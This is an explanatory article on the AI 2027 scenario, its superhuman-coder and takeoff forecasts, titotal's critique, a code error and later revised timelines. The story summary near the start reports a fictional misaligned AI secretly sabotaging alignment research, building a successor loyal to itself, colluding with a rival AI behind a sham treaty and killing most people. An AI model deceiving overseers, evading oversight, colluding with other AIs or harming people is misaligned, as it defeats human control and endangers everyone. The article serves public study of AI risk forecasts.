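# AI 2027 and its forecasts of superhuman coders and automated AI research

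## April 2025: the scenario and its path from superhuman coder to superintelligence

*AI 2027* (2025), by Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and colleagues, is a scenario of how artificial intelligence might overtake people at every kind of mental work within about two and a half years. The AI Futures Project, a nonprofit that Kokotajlo founded, published it on April 3, 2025. In its month-by-month story, AI takes over programming at a leading American company in early 2027, then AI research as a whole, and becomes superintelligent before the end of the year. Several supplements give the forecasts and the reasoning behind the story.

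Kokotajlo worked on scenario planning at OpenAI until 2024. Eli Lifland ranks first on the RAND Forecasting Initiative's all-time leaderboard. Thomas Larsen founded the Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group. Romeo Dean, then a student at Harvard, forecast chip supply and the state of security. Alexander, a well-known blogger, rewrote their drafts to make them more engaging.

The team got a hearing largely because of a post Kokotajlo had written four years earlier. In *What 2026 looks like*, Kokotajlo (2021) complained that most authors choose an ending and then arrange the story to reach it. He instead wrote a history of 2022, built 2023 on top of it, and continued year by year to 2026. More than a year before ChatGPT, he predicted models that reason in written steps, heavy use of computing power when answering, American limits on chip exports, and training runs costing $100 million. Alexander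 (2025), in *Introducing AI 2027*, also lists the misses. The export limits and an AI that beat people at the board game Diplomacy both came in 2022, well before the dates in the post, and the predicted flood of AI propaganda never came. The record is still impressive, but it is one forecast by one person, and it ends in 2026. *AI 2027* continues that post, and its boldest claims are about later years, for which Kokotajlo has no record.

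A scenario forecast describes one concrete course of events. Because every added detail can be wrong, it is less likely to be true as a whole than a vague statement. Lifland accepts this in an August 2026 interview, AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027*. He says the team tried to get the large features right and then filled in details it knew were improbable, such as the AI's exact goals, to which he recalls giving perhaps 10% or 20%. The detail lets a reader who disagrees say where the story first goes wrong, and the authors offered $2,500 for good rival scenarios. It also helps the authors find what they have failed to think through. They ran dozens of tabletop exercises, in which players take the parts of companies and governments. The exercises start in April 2027 of the story because, as AI Futures Project's *About Us* explains, that is the last point at which the story feels anything like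 a robust prediction.

### The story

AI Futures Project's *AI 2027* follows a fictional company called OpenBrain, whose American rivals trail it by three to nine months. By early 2026 no real company had so clear a lead, and AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026) replays the story with two competitors one month behind. OpenBrain builds its models mainly to be good at AI research, so that each can help build the next. Agent-1 speeds up the company's work on algorithms by half in early 2026, and Agent-2 triples the pace in January 2027. In February, Chinese spies steal Agent-2's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, and give them to DeepCent, China's leading AI company. DeepCent then stays only a few months behind, and nobody at OpenBrain or in the White House wants to be the one who slows down.

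Agent-3 arrives in March 2027 and takes over coding. OpenBrain runs 200,000 copies, equal to 50,000 of the best human coders, each working at 30 times human speed. By September, Agent-4 is better at AI research than any human. It is also misaligned, meaning its goals differ from those its makers tried to give it, and it secretly sabotages research that might expose this. Researchers notice, someone leaks their memo to the *New York Times*, and a committee of company and government officials has to decide whether to keep using Agent-4.

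In the "race" ending, the committee votes 6 to 4 to continue. Agent-4 designs Agent-5 to serve Agent-4, and most of the American government comes to rely on Agent-5 as a trusted adviser. A robot economy follows. The American and Chinese systems, both misaligned, strike a deal behind a sham peace treaty, and in mid-2030 their joint successor kills nearly everyone with biological weapons. In the "slowdown" ending, OpenBrain shuts Agent-4 down, brings in outside researchers and returns to models whose reasoning people can read. AI Futures Project's *Summary* describes the result as a superintelligence loyal to a small committee that happens to use its power fairly well.

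The authors first wrote the race ending, which they considered more plausible. Lifland said on AXRP that they tried for some time to write a good ending in which humanity had a comfortable margin, but could not find geopolitical assumptions that made it realistic.

### Most likely year and median year

The authors considered 2027 roughly the single most likely year (the mode) for superhuman AI to arrive, though many readers took the title as a prediction that it would arrive then. Their medians, the dates by which they thought arrival as likely as not, were later. This is because superhuman AI cannot arrive before today but can be delayed for decades, which gives the distribution a long tail of later dates.

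| Year of arrival | Probability | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 10% | 10% |
| 2027 | 20% | 30% |
| 2028 | 15% | 45% |
| 2029 | 10% | 55% |
| 2030 or later, or never | 45% | 100% |

A forecaster with these beliefs considers no single year more likely than 2027, but gives only a 30% chance of arrival by the end of that year and has a median of 2029. According to Alexander, Kokotajlo's own median was 2027 when the project began and 2028 by publication, while the other authors' medians were in the later 2020s or early 2030s. Alexander suggested reading the story as an 80th-percentile fast case, meaning that events would move at least as quickly in about one future in five. In November 2025 the authors added a note to the website to clear up the confusion.

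### Four milestones

An AI's time horizon is the length of the tasks it can complete at a given success rate, such as 50% or 80%, where length is the time a skilled human needs. A model with a 50% time horizon of two hours succeeds about half the time on tasks that take a skilled person two hours. *AI 2027* extrapolates this measure to forecast when coding will be automated. For the progress after that, it uses four milestones, which *Takeoff Forecast* (Kokotajlo and Lifland, 2025) defines as follows.

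- Superhuman coder (SC): with 5% of its computing power, the company can run 30 times as many AI agents as it has human researchers, and each agent on average completes the coding tasks of AI research 30 times faster than the company's best coder.
- Superhuman AI researcher (SAR): the same numbers and speed, but for the whole job of the best human AI researcher.
- Superintelligent AI researcher (SIAR): an AI vastly better than the best human researcher. On a logarithmic scale of skill, it stands twice as far above a SAR as a SAR stands above an automated version of the company's median researcher. It also keeps the 30-fold speed and numbers.
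- Artificial superintelligence (ASI): an AI that exceeds the best human professional, at every cognitive task, by twice as much as that professional exceeds the median one.

The difference between SC and SAR depends on dividing research into implementing experiments (writing the code, running it and watching for faults) and selecting them (having ideas, ranking them and drawing the right conclusions from results). Researchers call skill at selecting experiments research taste. Kokotajlo and Lifland expect AI to master implementation sooner, because examples of code are plentiful and a program can check whether code works, whereas nobody can quickly check whether a research idea was good. In the scenario, Agent-2 is nearly as good as the top human experts at engineering, but its taste would place it at the 25th percentile of OpenBrain's scientists.

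### How the takeoff forecast works

Takeoff is the period from the automation of coding to superintelligence. The takeoff forecast assumes a superhuman coder in March 2027 and estimates how long it would take to get from there to superintelligence. It leaves out any growth in the computing power used for training, since better algorithms can be used almost immediately while new chips take a long time to make.

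AI 2027 uses two estimates for each gap between milestones. One is the time human researchers would need to cross the gap without help from their new AI. The other is the AI R&D progress multiplier, which is the number of weeks of algorithmic progress without AI help that equal one week with it. Dividing the human time by the multiplier gives the calendar time. The multiplier applies only to software, so overall progress speeds up by less. In the story's June 2027, for instance, algorithms improve 10 times faster, but hardware still grows at its usual pace and supplies about half of normal progress, so AI as a whole advances about 5 times faster.

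| Gap | Humans alone: median years (80% interval) | Multiplier, start to end | Median calendar time | Median arrival (80% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SC to SAR | 4 (1.5 to 10), with a 15% chance of 0 | 5 to 25 | 0.3 years | July 2027 (March 2027 to March 2028) |
| SAR to SIAR | 19 (2.3 to 380) | 25 to 250 | 0.3 years | November 2027 (May 2027 to 2034) |
| SIAR to ASI | 95 (2.4 to 1,000,000) | 250 to 2,000 | 0.16 years | April 2028 (June 2027 to after 2100) |

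The lowest multiplier, 5, is far smaller than the speedup a superhuman coder would bring to coding alone. Kokotajlo and Lifland estimate that speedup at about 100 times, counting the extra copies and higher skill as well as the speed. The multiplier is lower because research also involves waiting for experiments to finish, discussing what they mean and deciding what to try next, and faster coding doesn't shorten those steps. If coding took half of a project's time, making it 100 times faster would make the whole project only about twice as fast.

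The authors get from there to 5 by arguing that a company with almost free coding would use it to get more out of its chips. It could use all its computing power on the most urgent project, because the next experiment would be ready as soon as the last one ended (a gain of 1.5 to 3 times). It could also redesign experiments to be smaller (1.2 to 2), catch bugs before they ruin a run (1.2 to 2) and test more variables at once (1.1 to 1.5). But thousands of copies of one model would share the same blind spots, which would reduce the gain (0.8 to 1). These ranges multiply to about 5.8, which the authors lower to 5 and call a guess.

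The first gap would take humans four years of work. If the multiplier climbs exponentially from 5 at the start of that work to 25 at the end, it averages about 6 over the first year's worth, which therefore takes two months. The second year's worth takes about 1.3 months, the third 0.9 and the fourth 0.6, for a total of a little under five months, or 0.4 years. In general, if humans need *Y* years and the multiplier climbs exponentially from *a* to *b*, the calendar time is *Y* × (1/*a* − 1/*b*) / ln(*b*/*a*), which for this gap is about a tenth of *Y*.

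The simulation's median for the first gap is 0.3 years because there is a 15% chance that the first superhuman coder is already a superhuman AI researcher. Including that chance lowers the median human time from 4 years to about 3.4, and a tenth of that is 0.34. The same formula gives 0.30 years for the second gap and 0.16 for the third, in line with the published medians. The three gaps add up to about ten months, but the median date for superintelligence is thirteen months after the superhuman coder. The medians of skewed distributions do not add up to the median of the total, because a slow gap can lengthen the total by much more than a fast one can shorten it. The scenario reaches superintelligence in December 2027, four months before the forecast's median.

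### Where the numbers come from

The four-year estimate for the first gap combines three cases. The missing skills might require only new training exercises (two years), exercises that need much more computing power (about five years), or a scientific advance (also about five years). Kokotajlo and Lifland chose these figures by intuition, with some reference to how fast the field had overcome similar obstacles in the past decade.

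The 19 years come from a small model of diminishing returns, in which each doubling of cumulative research effort raises AI skill by a fixed factor. The forecast assumes that about 10 years of research at the 2025 rate would lead to an automated median researcher, and that humans would need 5 more to reach a SAR. Total effort therefore grows by half, from 10 to 15. By definition, the gap from SAR to SIAR is twice the gap from median researcher to SAR, so effort must grow by half two more times, from 15 to about 34, which takes 19 years. If the step from median researcher to SAR took 10 years instead of 5, the result would be 60 years. For the last gap, the forecast assumes a jump about one and a half times as large as the one before, with anything from 0.3 to 7.5 times as plausible. This multiple enters the calculation as an exponent, so the 80% interval runs from 2.4 years to a million.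 The forecast says the upper end is probably too high.

Much of the forecast depends on how quickly returns to research diminish. Tom Davidson, who built an influential model of takeoff in 2023, measures this with *r*, the number of times the value of AI labour doubles when cumulative research effort doubles once. While *r* stays above 1, progress keeps accelerating. The 19-year estimate implies an *r* of about 4. Davidson's best guess was 2 in 2022 and 1.2 by the time of the forecast. He mostly measures how much less computing power newer algorithms need to match an old result. Kokotajlo and Lifland reply that this undercounts new abilities, which older methods might never have reached at any amount of computing power. Their point is reasonable and supports a higher *r*, but it doesn't establish how much higher.

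The larger multipliers also rest on little evidence. The method that gave 5.8 for the SC gave 417 for the SAR. The authors set this aside because it felt too high and relied on two other methods, which gave 26 and 24. The method that gave 26 starts with workers who think 30 times faster but have no more chips for experiments. Based on an informal poll of six AI safety researchers, adjusted because work at leading companies needs more chips, the authors estimated that the chip shortage would cut the 30 to about 7. Further factors for extra copies, higher skill and lack of diversity bring this to 26. The skill factor draws on the answers of eight acquaintances who work or have worked at OpenAI or Google DeepMind. Their median answer was that research would go 6.25 times faster if everyone in the company were as good as the best person than if everyone were as good as the median. For taste alone,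 the figure was 3.25. A SIAR is above a SAR by twice the gap between the median and best researcher, so the SAR's multiplier of about 25 is multiplied by 3.25 squared, or about 10, to give 250. The final 2,000 is a rough extension of the same reasoning.

So nearly every input is a judgement, as the authors acknowledged in a disclaimer added in December 2025. The simulation also treats the multipliers as known, so even its very wide intervals omit a large source of uncertainty. Lifland told AXRP that the human-only years are the method's biggest weakness, since it is hard even to know how to ask about them. Professional forecasters from the firm FutureSearch made their own estimates, with medians of 0.55 years for the first gap and one year for the second. That is two to three times slower, though still very fast. The exercise does establish that if AI multiplies the pace of research by tens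 and then hundreds, even a century of human work fits into months.

### The objection from Amdahl's law

*AI 2027 is a Bet Against Amdahl's Law*, an essay that drew replies from Kokotajlo and Lifland, examines whether multipliers of that size are possible. Under Amdahl's law, a principle from computer engineering, if some share of a process cannot go any faster, the speedup of the whole can never exceed one divided by that share. The essay points out that AI research includes collecting and cleaning data, designing tests, managing training runs and much else. If AI masters nearly all of these activities but cannot help with a few that make up 1% of the work, progress can go at most 100 times faster, far short of 250 or 2,000.

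Kokotajlo and Lifland had anticipated a version of this in their forecast. If an AI chose experiments superbly but did nothing to speed up their implementation, which takes half of researchers' time, Amdahl's law would seem to cap the speedup at a factor of two. But if researchers learned several times as much from each experiment, progress could more than double, because they would no longer need to repeat the old process step by step. The essay responds that research is more than the product of two factors, and that choosing good experiments is an advanced skill that AI will probably acquire late.

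The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt gave the stronger reply, in the discussion below the essay. He argued that each milestone already refers to the AI's weakest relevant skill. A SAR does the whole job of the best human researcher, so it must be able to do any task that would otherwise hold it back, and it works 30 times faster and in 30 times as many copies. Lifland's side added only that a SAR might be slightly worse than people at a few activities. On this reading, the law still limits the SC, whose multiplier of 5 already allows for it, but no unautomated task remains to limit a SAR. The fixed supply of chips for experiments could still hold a SAR back, and Greenblatt considered that the important open question.

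The critic largely accepted this but objected that if a SAR must be able to do everything that goes into building better models, 1.5 to 10 years looks too short for humans to get there from an SC. The reply therefore defends the multipliers by making the milestone harder to reach, which makes the forecast depend more on the human-only times, its least supported numbers. Greenblatt himself thought the multipliers were too high and the human-only times somewhat too long. He expected a somewhat slower takeoff, with a substantial chance of a much slower one.

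*When Decades Become Days*, a later essay by the same critic, argues that automating 80% of engineers' work would not make research 5 times faster, because progress also depends on chips and data. It adds that a takeoff this quick would have to happen almost entirely inside the laboratory. Waymo, Google's self-driving car project, learned only from real use that its idle cars, parked together at night, would honk at one another for hours. An AI that had to surpass people at biology or at running a business within months would have little time for such lessons. In the discussion of the first essay, the forecasters answered that skill at long and varied tasks should carry over from research to other fields, and that an AI that learns from very little data could pick up the rest quickly. They conceded that the forecast had not argued this step thoroughly.

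## April to June 2025: how the arrival of superhuman coders was forecast, and titotal's critique

The takeoff forecast starts from a superhuman coder in March 2027. A separate supplement, *Timelines Forecast* (Lifland and Jurkovic, 2025), makes the case for that date. It estimates the date by two methods, and forecasters from FutureSearch added their own numbers. Each forecaster then adjusted the results for factors outside the models, such as geopolitics and the economy, to reach an overall forecast. Nikola Jurkovic was a part-time intern at METR, which measures what AI systems can do.

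| Median year for SC (80% interval), April 2025 | Lifland | Jurkovic | FutureSearch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time-horizon method | 2027 (2025 to 2039) | 2027 (2025 to 2033) | none |
| Benchmarks-and-gaps method | 2028 (2025 to after 2050) | 2027 (2025 to 2044) | 2032 (2026 to after 2050) |
| Overall forecast | 2030 (2026 to after 2050) | 2028 (2026 to 2040) | 2033 (2027 to after 2050) |

### Extending the time-horizon trend

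METR had found that the time horizon of the best AI models doubled about every seven months between 2019 and 2025, but about every three and a half months from 2024 on. The faster rate was based on only a few models. Lifland and Jurkovic settled on a doubling time of 4.5 months, with an 80% interval of 2.5 to 9 months. They started from Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which had a time horizon of 15 minutes at 80% success.

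They disagreed about how long a horizon an SC needs. Jurkovic's median was 1.5 months. He pointed out that METR's human testers had a horizon of only about 90 minutes on the same tasks, so an AI might beat people at much coding work well before its horizon reached years. Lifland thought an SC would need to handle real projects that take about six months. He raised this to 10 years on METR's scale because METR's tasks lack some difficulties of real work and METR timed competent people new to the code, who are slower than a company's best engineers. His 80% interval ran from one month to 1,200 years.

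The forecast uses working time, at 2,000 hours a year, so 1.5 months is 250 hours. That is 1,000 times 15 minutes, or about ten doublings. At 4.5 months each, ten doublings take 45 months and end in December 2028.

This is the exponential case. Lifland put the chance of superexponential growth at 45%, and Jurkovic put it at 40%. In that case, each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before, so the first takes 4.5 months, the second 4.05 and the tenth 1.7. The ten doublings together take about 29 months, which brings the date forward to August 2027. The total for *n* doublings is 45 × (1 − 0.9ⁿ) months.

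| Horizon required | Doublings from 15 minutes | Constant doubling time | Each doubling 10% shorter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 months | 10 | 45 months (December 2028) | 29 months (August 2027) |
| 10 years | 16.3 | 73 months (April 2031) | 37 months (April 2028) |
| 1,200 years | 23.2 | 104 months (November 2033) | 41 months (August 2028) |
| Infinite | no limit | never | 45 months (December 2028) |

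As *n* grows, 0.9ⁿ shrinks towards zero, so even infinitely many doublings fit into 45 months. That limit is the first doubling time divided by the 10% reduction, so it doesn't depend on the starting horizon. An AI that began with a horizon of 15 nanoseconds would need about 36 extra doublings, but on this curve it would still reach an infinite horizon in December 2028. The disagreement about the required horizon is also nearly irrelevant on the superexponential curve, where going from 1.5 months to 10 years takes less than eight months, compared with 28 on the exponential curve.

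The full simulation draws thousands of combinations of these inputs. It adds about four months for making the AI fast and cheap enough to count as an SC, and subtracts about one month because companies have better models in-house than they have released. It also assumes that AI speeds up AI research along the way, which makes all the dates earlier. Lifland's median was August 2027.

### From a benchmark to real work

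Lifland gave more weight to the benchmarks-and-gaps method. It begins with RE-Bench, METR's set of research engineering tasks, such as making code run faster. The forecasters used five of the seven tasks and treated an average score of 1.5 as saturation, which is roughly what the best human would score with eight hours per task. The best AI score at the time was about 0.6. Because the tasks provide an automatic score and involve little existing code, an AI could pass this test without being a superhuman coder. The forecasters therefore estimated how many months of progress, at the pace of 2024, would close each remaining gap between the two.

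| Gap (median months at the 2024 pace) | Lifland | Jurkovic | FutureSearch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Month-long coding projects | 18 | 16 | 12.7 |
| Codebases of over 500,000 lines | 3 | 3 | 11 |
| Vague goals and no tests supplied | 6 | 3 | 18.3 |
| Several interacting projects | 1.4 | 1.2 | 2 |
| Skills specific to AI companies | 1.7 | 0.4 | 2.4 |
| Required speed and low cost | 6.9 | 6 | 13.5 |
| Anything overlooked | 5.5 | 3 | 14.7 |
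| Simple sum | 42.5 | 32.6 | 74.6 |

Lifland's figure for missing feedback shows how loose these estimates are. He guessed that removing automatic scores from RE-Bench would add 1 to 18 months. He multiplied this by 2 to 10 because real work is even vaguer, then took 10% to 50% of the result because an AI that could manage month-long projects would already have most of the skill needed. The AI model o3-mini combined the ranges into 0.8 to 45 months, which seemed about right to him. Jurkovic instead used data from METR, where the best AI performance on messier tasks trailed performance on cleaner ones by 15 months for short tasks and 7 months for long ones. He estimated only three months because he expected much of the gap to close before this stage.

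FutureSearch accepted the method and roughly agreed about when AI would saturate RE-Bench, but it disagreed about everything after that, for reasons Dan Schwarz of FutureSearch explained separately. The largest disagreement was about missing feedback. Developers train AI on human ratings or on tests that a computer can run, and a six-month project offers few of either. Schwarz argued that if people need six months to produce or check one example, developers can hardly teach the skill much faster than that. He also considered a change of 20,000 lines in a huge codebase a different kind of task from a small change, so extending the trend in lines of code might mislead. FutureSearch expected the cost of running AI to fall about tenfold a year, while Lifland had started from estimates of around fiftyfold. Its main candidate for an unforeseen problem was coordination, since a team of agents must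 decide which approach to try first and who does which part.

FutureSearch moved its median forecast from January 2032 to November 2033 to account for political interference, trouble at the leading companies and the chance that those companies would not put coding first. No existing test could settle the differences between the forecasts in advance. The other forecasters drifted towards FutureSearch's later dates during 2025, according to FutureSearch's *AI 2027 Update* (2026), although in early 2026 Kokotajlo and Lifland moved back towards earlier dates.

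### The May revision

On May 7, 2025, Lifland revised both models after suggestions from Peter Johnson. The largest change was to add diminishing returns to research effort, so that extra help from AI adds less progress than before. This alone added 13 months to the time-horizon median and 8 months to the benchmarks-and-gaps median. Lifland had also assumed that superexponential growth would either start at once or never start. He now gave it a 25% chance of applying from the start and a rising chance as horizons lengthen. The time-horizon median moved from August 2027 to February 2029, and the benchmarks-and-gaps median from December 2028 to March 2030.

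### titotal's critique and the replies

In June 2025 titotal, a computational physicist who blogs under that name, published a long examination of the supplement and its code, mostly concerning the April version. Lifland checked the draft for factual errors and replied publicly the same month. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2025) replied more fully in December, going through the objections one by one in *Response to titotal’s critique of our AI 2027 timelines model*.

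**The case for superexponential growth.** The supplement gave a superexponential curve over 40% of the probability but offered little support for it. One argument, in a footnote, was that companies had shortened the delay between training a model and releasing it. titotal showed that this implies slower progress, not faster. If GPT-4 was released seven months after training and a later model only one month after, their training dates were six months further apart than their release dates. Lifland withdrew the argument. titotal also argued, and the forecasters agreed, that the faster doubling since 2024 was weak evidence because it could equally be a temporary boost or a new constant pace.

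The remaining argument was that long tasks resemble one another, so going from one month to two is easier than going from one day to two. titotal doubted this for AI, which learns from examples and has far more of them for short tasks. In a later exchange, titotal added that, on the median inputs, the curve goes from 1,000 to 10,000 work-years in about five weeks. That is before counting any help from AI, and five weeks is too short to add much computing power or data.

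Lifland and Kokotajlo nevertheless concluded that they should have given superexponential growth a probability above 45%. Their main argument relies on measuring horizons in human working time. An AI better than people at tasks of every length would have an infinite horizon, which exponential growth never reaches. If such an AI is possible with finite computing power, growth must at some point become faster than exponential. They also argued that doubling a horizon of 1,000 years depends mostly on general skills, such as planning and catching one's own mistakes, while doubling a horizon of one minute depends more on scattered pieces of knowledge.

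Both arguments are reasonable for very long horizons, but a forecast of SC by 2027 requires the acceleration to start at horizons of minutes or hours. Lifland thought it would become substantial somewhere between weeks and months. When he estimated the difficulty of various doublings without checking what his answers implied, they gave a reduction of about 7% per doubling between hours and weeks, and about 30% between weeks and years. He concluded that the 10% curve was too aggressive at short horizons relative to long ones.

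A Reddit user set the starting horizon in the code to 15 nanoseconds, and the most likely arrival date for superhuman coders was still in mid-2026. titotal objected that a forecast should change if AI is a billion times less capable today. The forecasters answered that anyone who lowers the starting horizon should also lengthen the first doubling time, because the ease of a doubling depends on how capable the AI already is. Doing so shifts the whole curve to the right and removes the absurd result. The two inputs are therefore not independent, although the code let users change one without the other. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Analyzing A Critique Of The AI 2027 Timeline Forecasts*, agreed that the model breaks when only the starting horizon is changed this much, but thought it mattered little because nobody proposed starting from nanoseconds.

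The April version treated the 10% reduction as certain, and the May revision gave it a range. titotal considered the reduction one of the most influential numbers in the model.

Both methods assume that AI increasingly speeds up work on algorithms as superhuman coders get closer. On Lifland's estimates, the multiplier rises from about 1.1 to 8.5. Even the case labelled "exponential" therefore grows faster than exponentially in calendar time. The forecasters later clarified this in the text. By titotal's calculation, removing these speedups from Lifland's benchmarks-and-gaps model delayed the median forecast by four years.

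To test this part, titotal ran the simulation backwards and found it implied that algorithmic progress in 2025 was 66% faster than in 2022, whereas Jurkovic had estimated that AI help added only 3% to 30%. For earlier years the multiplier fell below 1, which would mean that AI tools had slowed researchers before they had those tools. Lifland and Kokotajlo traced the problem to an error in the code. Lifland had meant the gain from AI (the multiplier minus one) to grow by a constant percentage for each month of progress, but the code applied that rule to the multiplier itself. Halfway to SC, the code gave a multiplier of √(1.1 × 8.5), or 3.06, while the intended rule gives 1 + √(0.1 × 7.5), or 1.87.

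The error's effect on dates is easy to reproduce. The typical path to SC needed about 60 months of progress at the 2024 pace, half from algorithms and half from computing power. With the error, the growing multiplier shortens this to about 31 months, compared with about 39 under the intended rule. The difference is about eight months in this calculation and was nine in the full simulation.

Together with the May changes, the correction moved Lifland's time-horizon median from August 2027 to November 2029 and lowered the probability of SC by the end of 2027 from about 55% to 30%. Hardly any of this change came from news about AI, so the first published median deserved much less trust than its precision to the month suggested. The forecasters paid titotal and Johnson $500 each under a bounty for finding mistakes.

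The supplement fitted an S-shaped curve to past RE-Bench scores and projected that they would level off in 2026. titotal found that the simulation never used this result. Instead, each forecaster had entered a date range by hand, September 2025 to January 2031 for Lifland and August 2025 to November 2026 for Jurkovic. titotal first said that the write-up omitted these ranges, but retracted the claim because a table listed them. The forecasters replied that the fitted curve had informed their judgement, and they reworded the text. They largely accepted that the RE-Bench step served no purpose. It was left over from a draft written before METR's time-horizon report, and they dropped it from the model that replaced this one in December.

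titotal also objected that the curve fit depended on a guessed maximum score of 2.0. Left to find its own maximum, the fit put the ceiling close to the scores AI had already reached. Here the forecasters had the better of the argument, because METR's reference solutions score 1.0 and people have shown that higher scores are possible.

A graph on the scenario's website showed time horizons rising to the level of a superhuman coder in March 2027. Alexander and Kokotajlo later pointed to new AI models that landed on its curve as support for the forecast. But Lifland had drawn the curve separately from the timelines model because he ran out of time to plot a real simulation, and he meant each doubling to be 15% easier than the last instead of 10%. The graph also omitted two early models and showed Claude 3.7 Sonnet at 30 minutes instead of 15. Months later the team found another error in the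 formula behind the curve.

The forecasters apologised and replaced the graph. They added that the mistaken curve was higher in 2025 than a typical simulated path to a superhuman coder in March 2027, so the new AI models were ahead of their actual forecast and the graph had understated their case. This is a fair point about the pace of progress in 2025, but as they acknowledged, it is only weak evidence about whether growth is superexponential.

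METR's data contained only 11 models. titotal fitted two different curves to them, each with three adjustable numbers, and the two were almost indistinguishable over the past. By 2030, one reached an infinite horizon and the other only a few months. titotal then sketched six possible futures to show how much the forecast depends on the choice of curve. If the horizon kept doubling at METR's long-run rate, it would meet Jurkovic's requirement in 2031 and Lifland's in 2035. At the faster recent rate, it would meet them in mid-2027 and mid-2029, and if it levelled off at ten hours, it would never meet either.

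Lifland and Kokotajlo agreed with this section of titotal's critique and said it would have suited their own blog, but they disagreed about what follows from it. In titotal's view, people should not base life decisions on a model that lacks both a strong theoretical basis and a good match with past data, as this one did. They should instead make plans that hold up under extreme uncertainty. The forecasters replied that "vibes+modeling" is better than vibes alone, and that many decisions depend on a date anyway. Someone choosing whether to start law school, for example, has to assume something about how long legal careers will last. They added that plans that hold up under uncertainty must also allow for AI arriving soon.

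Other readers mostly took a middle position. *The practical value of flawed models* defended the use of imperfect models, although its writer had set the chance of superexponential growth to about zero when trying out the code. Mowshowitz thought titotal was holding the forecast to the standards of physics, but agreed that it had too little uncertainty and handled past speedups badly. He would have kept something like the time-horizon method and used the list of gaps only as an informal guide.

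Defenders of explicit modelling are right that it makes forecasts easier to check. An outsider could find an error that shifted the forecast by nine months because the forecasters had published their code, and nobody can check a hunch that way. The model's dates were not necessarily more accurate than a hunch, since most of its inputs were hunches. Lifland did not take the output at face value either, and his overall median in April was 2030, later than either of his models gave.

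## December 2025 to August 2026: a new model, later dates, then earlier ones

AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), published at the end of December, presents a single simulation that replaced the team's two timelines methods and its takeoff forecast. Each run follows a leading company from the present to superintelligence and measures progress in effective compute, which is training compute adjusted for better algorithms. As effective compute grows, AI gets better at research, which improves the algorithms and raises effective compute further. Unlike the old takeoff forecast, which held the company's computing power fixed, the new model lets it grow.

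### Automated coders and TED-AI

The simulation came with two new milestones. One is the automated coder (AC), an AI that can replace the company's whole coding staff. An AI would qualify if, using 5% of a present-day company's computing power, it could get as much coding done alone as the company's human coders would without any AI. In later posts, the authors describe AC as the point at which the company would sooner lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI for coding. AC is easier to reach than the superhuman coder (SC) of *AI 2027* because it doesn't require the 30-fold speed and numbers.

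A reader objected that no company will face such a choice, and that losing all its engineers could be anything from catastrophic to manageable. The team accepted this in the comments at AI Futures Project, but said every alternative it had considered seemed worse.

Top-expert-dominating AI (TED-AI) matches or beats the best human experts at practically all mental work. An AI qualifies if, given a large technology company's resources and three months to prepare, it could automate 95% of remote jobs in the United States, though not necessarily all at once. The authors use TED-AI as their definition of artificial general intelligence (AGI). They also made the superhuman AI researcher (SAR) easier to reach, so that it now needs only to match the judgement of a research staff who are all as good as the company's best person, again without the extra speed and numbers.

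### The three stages

The first stage ends with AC. The model extends METR's time-horizon trend up to whatever horizon the user thinks an AC needs. It projects slower growth than the trend if growth in chips and staff slows, and faster growth if AI speeds up research or if long horizons are easier to double than short ones.

In the second stage, AI catches up with the best human researcher in research taste, the skill of choosing experiments and learning from them. This stage goes quickly if the first AC already has good taste, or if taste improves fast as effective compute grows. It goes slowly if the company has far too few chips to run experiments with all the code it has.

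The third stage is the feedback loop after AI has taken over the research. Better taste produces better algorithms, which produce better taste, while good ideas become harder to find. If taste improves fast enough to outweigh that difficulty, each doubling of research speed takes less time than the one before, even without new chips. In the old takeoff forecast, each doubling took about 0.7 times as long as the last. In the new model, with Lifland's median inputs, each takes 1.2 times as long, so taste alone would not sustain an explosion. Most of the difference comes from a new estimate of how fast AI gains taste, based on how quickly AI has passed through the human range at other skills. The estimate is very uncertain. In 38% of simulations the doublings get faster, and in 17% they speed up at least as much as in the old forecast.

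Growth in chips can still make the takeoff short. Lifland's version of the model gave a 26% chance of getting from AC to superintelligence within one year and 43% within three. He raised these to 30% and 60% in his own forecast, mainly because the model leaves out AI's contribution to chip design, chip production and the wider economy.

### Why the dates moved back

With every input set to Lifland's median, the April 2025 time-horizon method put SC in January 2027 if growth was superexponential and in September 2028 if it was exponential. The new model put it in December 2031, 3.25 to 5 years later. AI Futures Project breaks down the five-year difference as follows.

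- About two years come from expecting less help from AI before SC. The old method had ignored diminishing returns to research, and it had overestimated AI's help along the way, partly because of the coding error found in 2025.
- About one year comes from slower expected growth in the company's chips and staff.
- About one year comes from counting the computing power that experiments need. The old method counted only labour.
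- About one year comes from revised inputs. Of this, 0.6 years reflects time horizons at 80% success growing more slowly than expected.

So most of the change came from correcting the model, and relatively little from news about AI. Much of the change also predated December, because the comparison uses the model as first published, and corrections earlier in 2025 had already pushed that model's median back by more than two years.

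The authors' personal forecasts had always differed from the model's. Lifland's median for SC was already 2030 in April 2025, because he distrusted his own model, and in December he put AC in mid-2032. Kokotajlo's median for TED-AI moved about two and a half years, from 2028 to December 2030. Lifland's moved from 2031 to January 2035, nearly as large a change as the model's.

Kokotajlo mostly deferred to the model over his own intuition. He still expected roughly the events of *AI 2027*, perhaps a year or two later and without one company so far ahead. He was also nervous about relying so heavily on METR's trend. With his other inputs fixed, replacing superexponential growth with exponential growth moved his forecast for AC from 2029 to 2034, or to 2030 if he also assumed the faster doubling time seen since 2024. He would have preferred to extrapolate how much AI speeds up programmers, but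 there was no good data.

### The reported delay

In January 2026 several newspapers reported that the authors had pushed back their predicted date for doomsday. The Independent's *AI ‘could be last technology humanity ever builds’* reported a delay of about three years, with autonomous AI coding now forecast for the 2030s instead of 2027 and superintelligence for 2034.

AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026) makes two main objections to this. The reports compared the most likely year from the old forecast with a median from the new one, although the old medians had been later than 2027. They also treated the default dates on the model's website as Kokotajlo's view, although those dates were based on Lifland's inputs. Some articles also implied that the authors had once been confident of 2027. The authors admitted that they had not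 displayed their old medians or new most likely year very prominently. One of them said in the comments on the piece that they had written to the publications and that only one had replied, denying any error.

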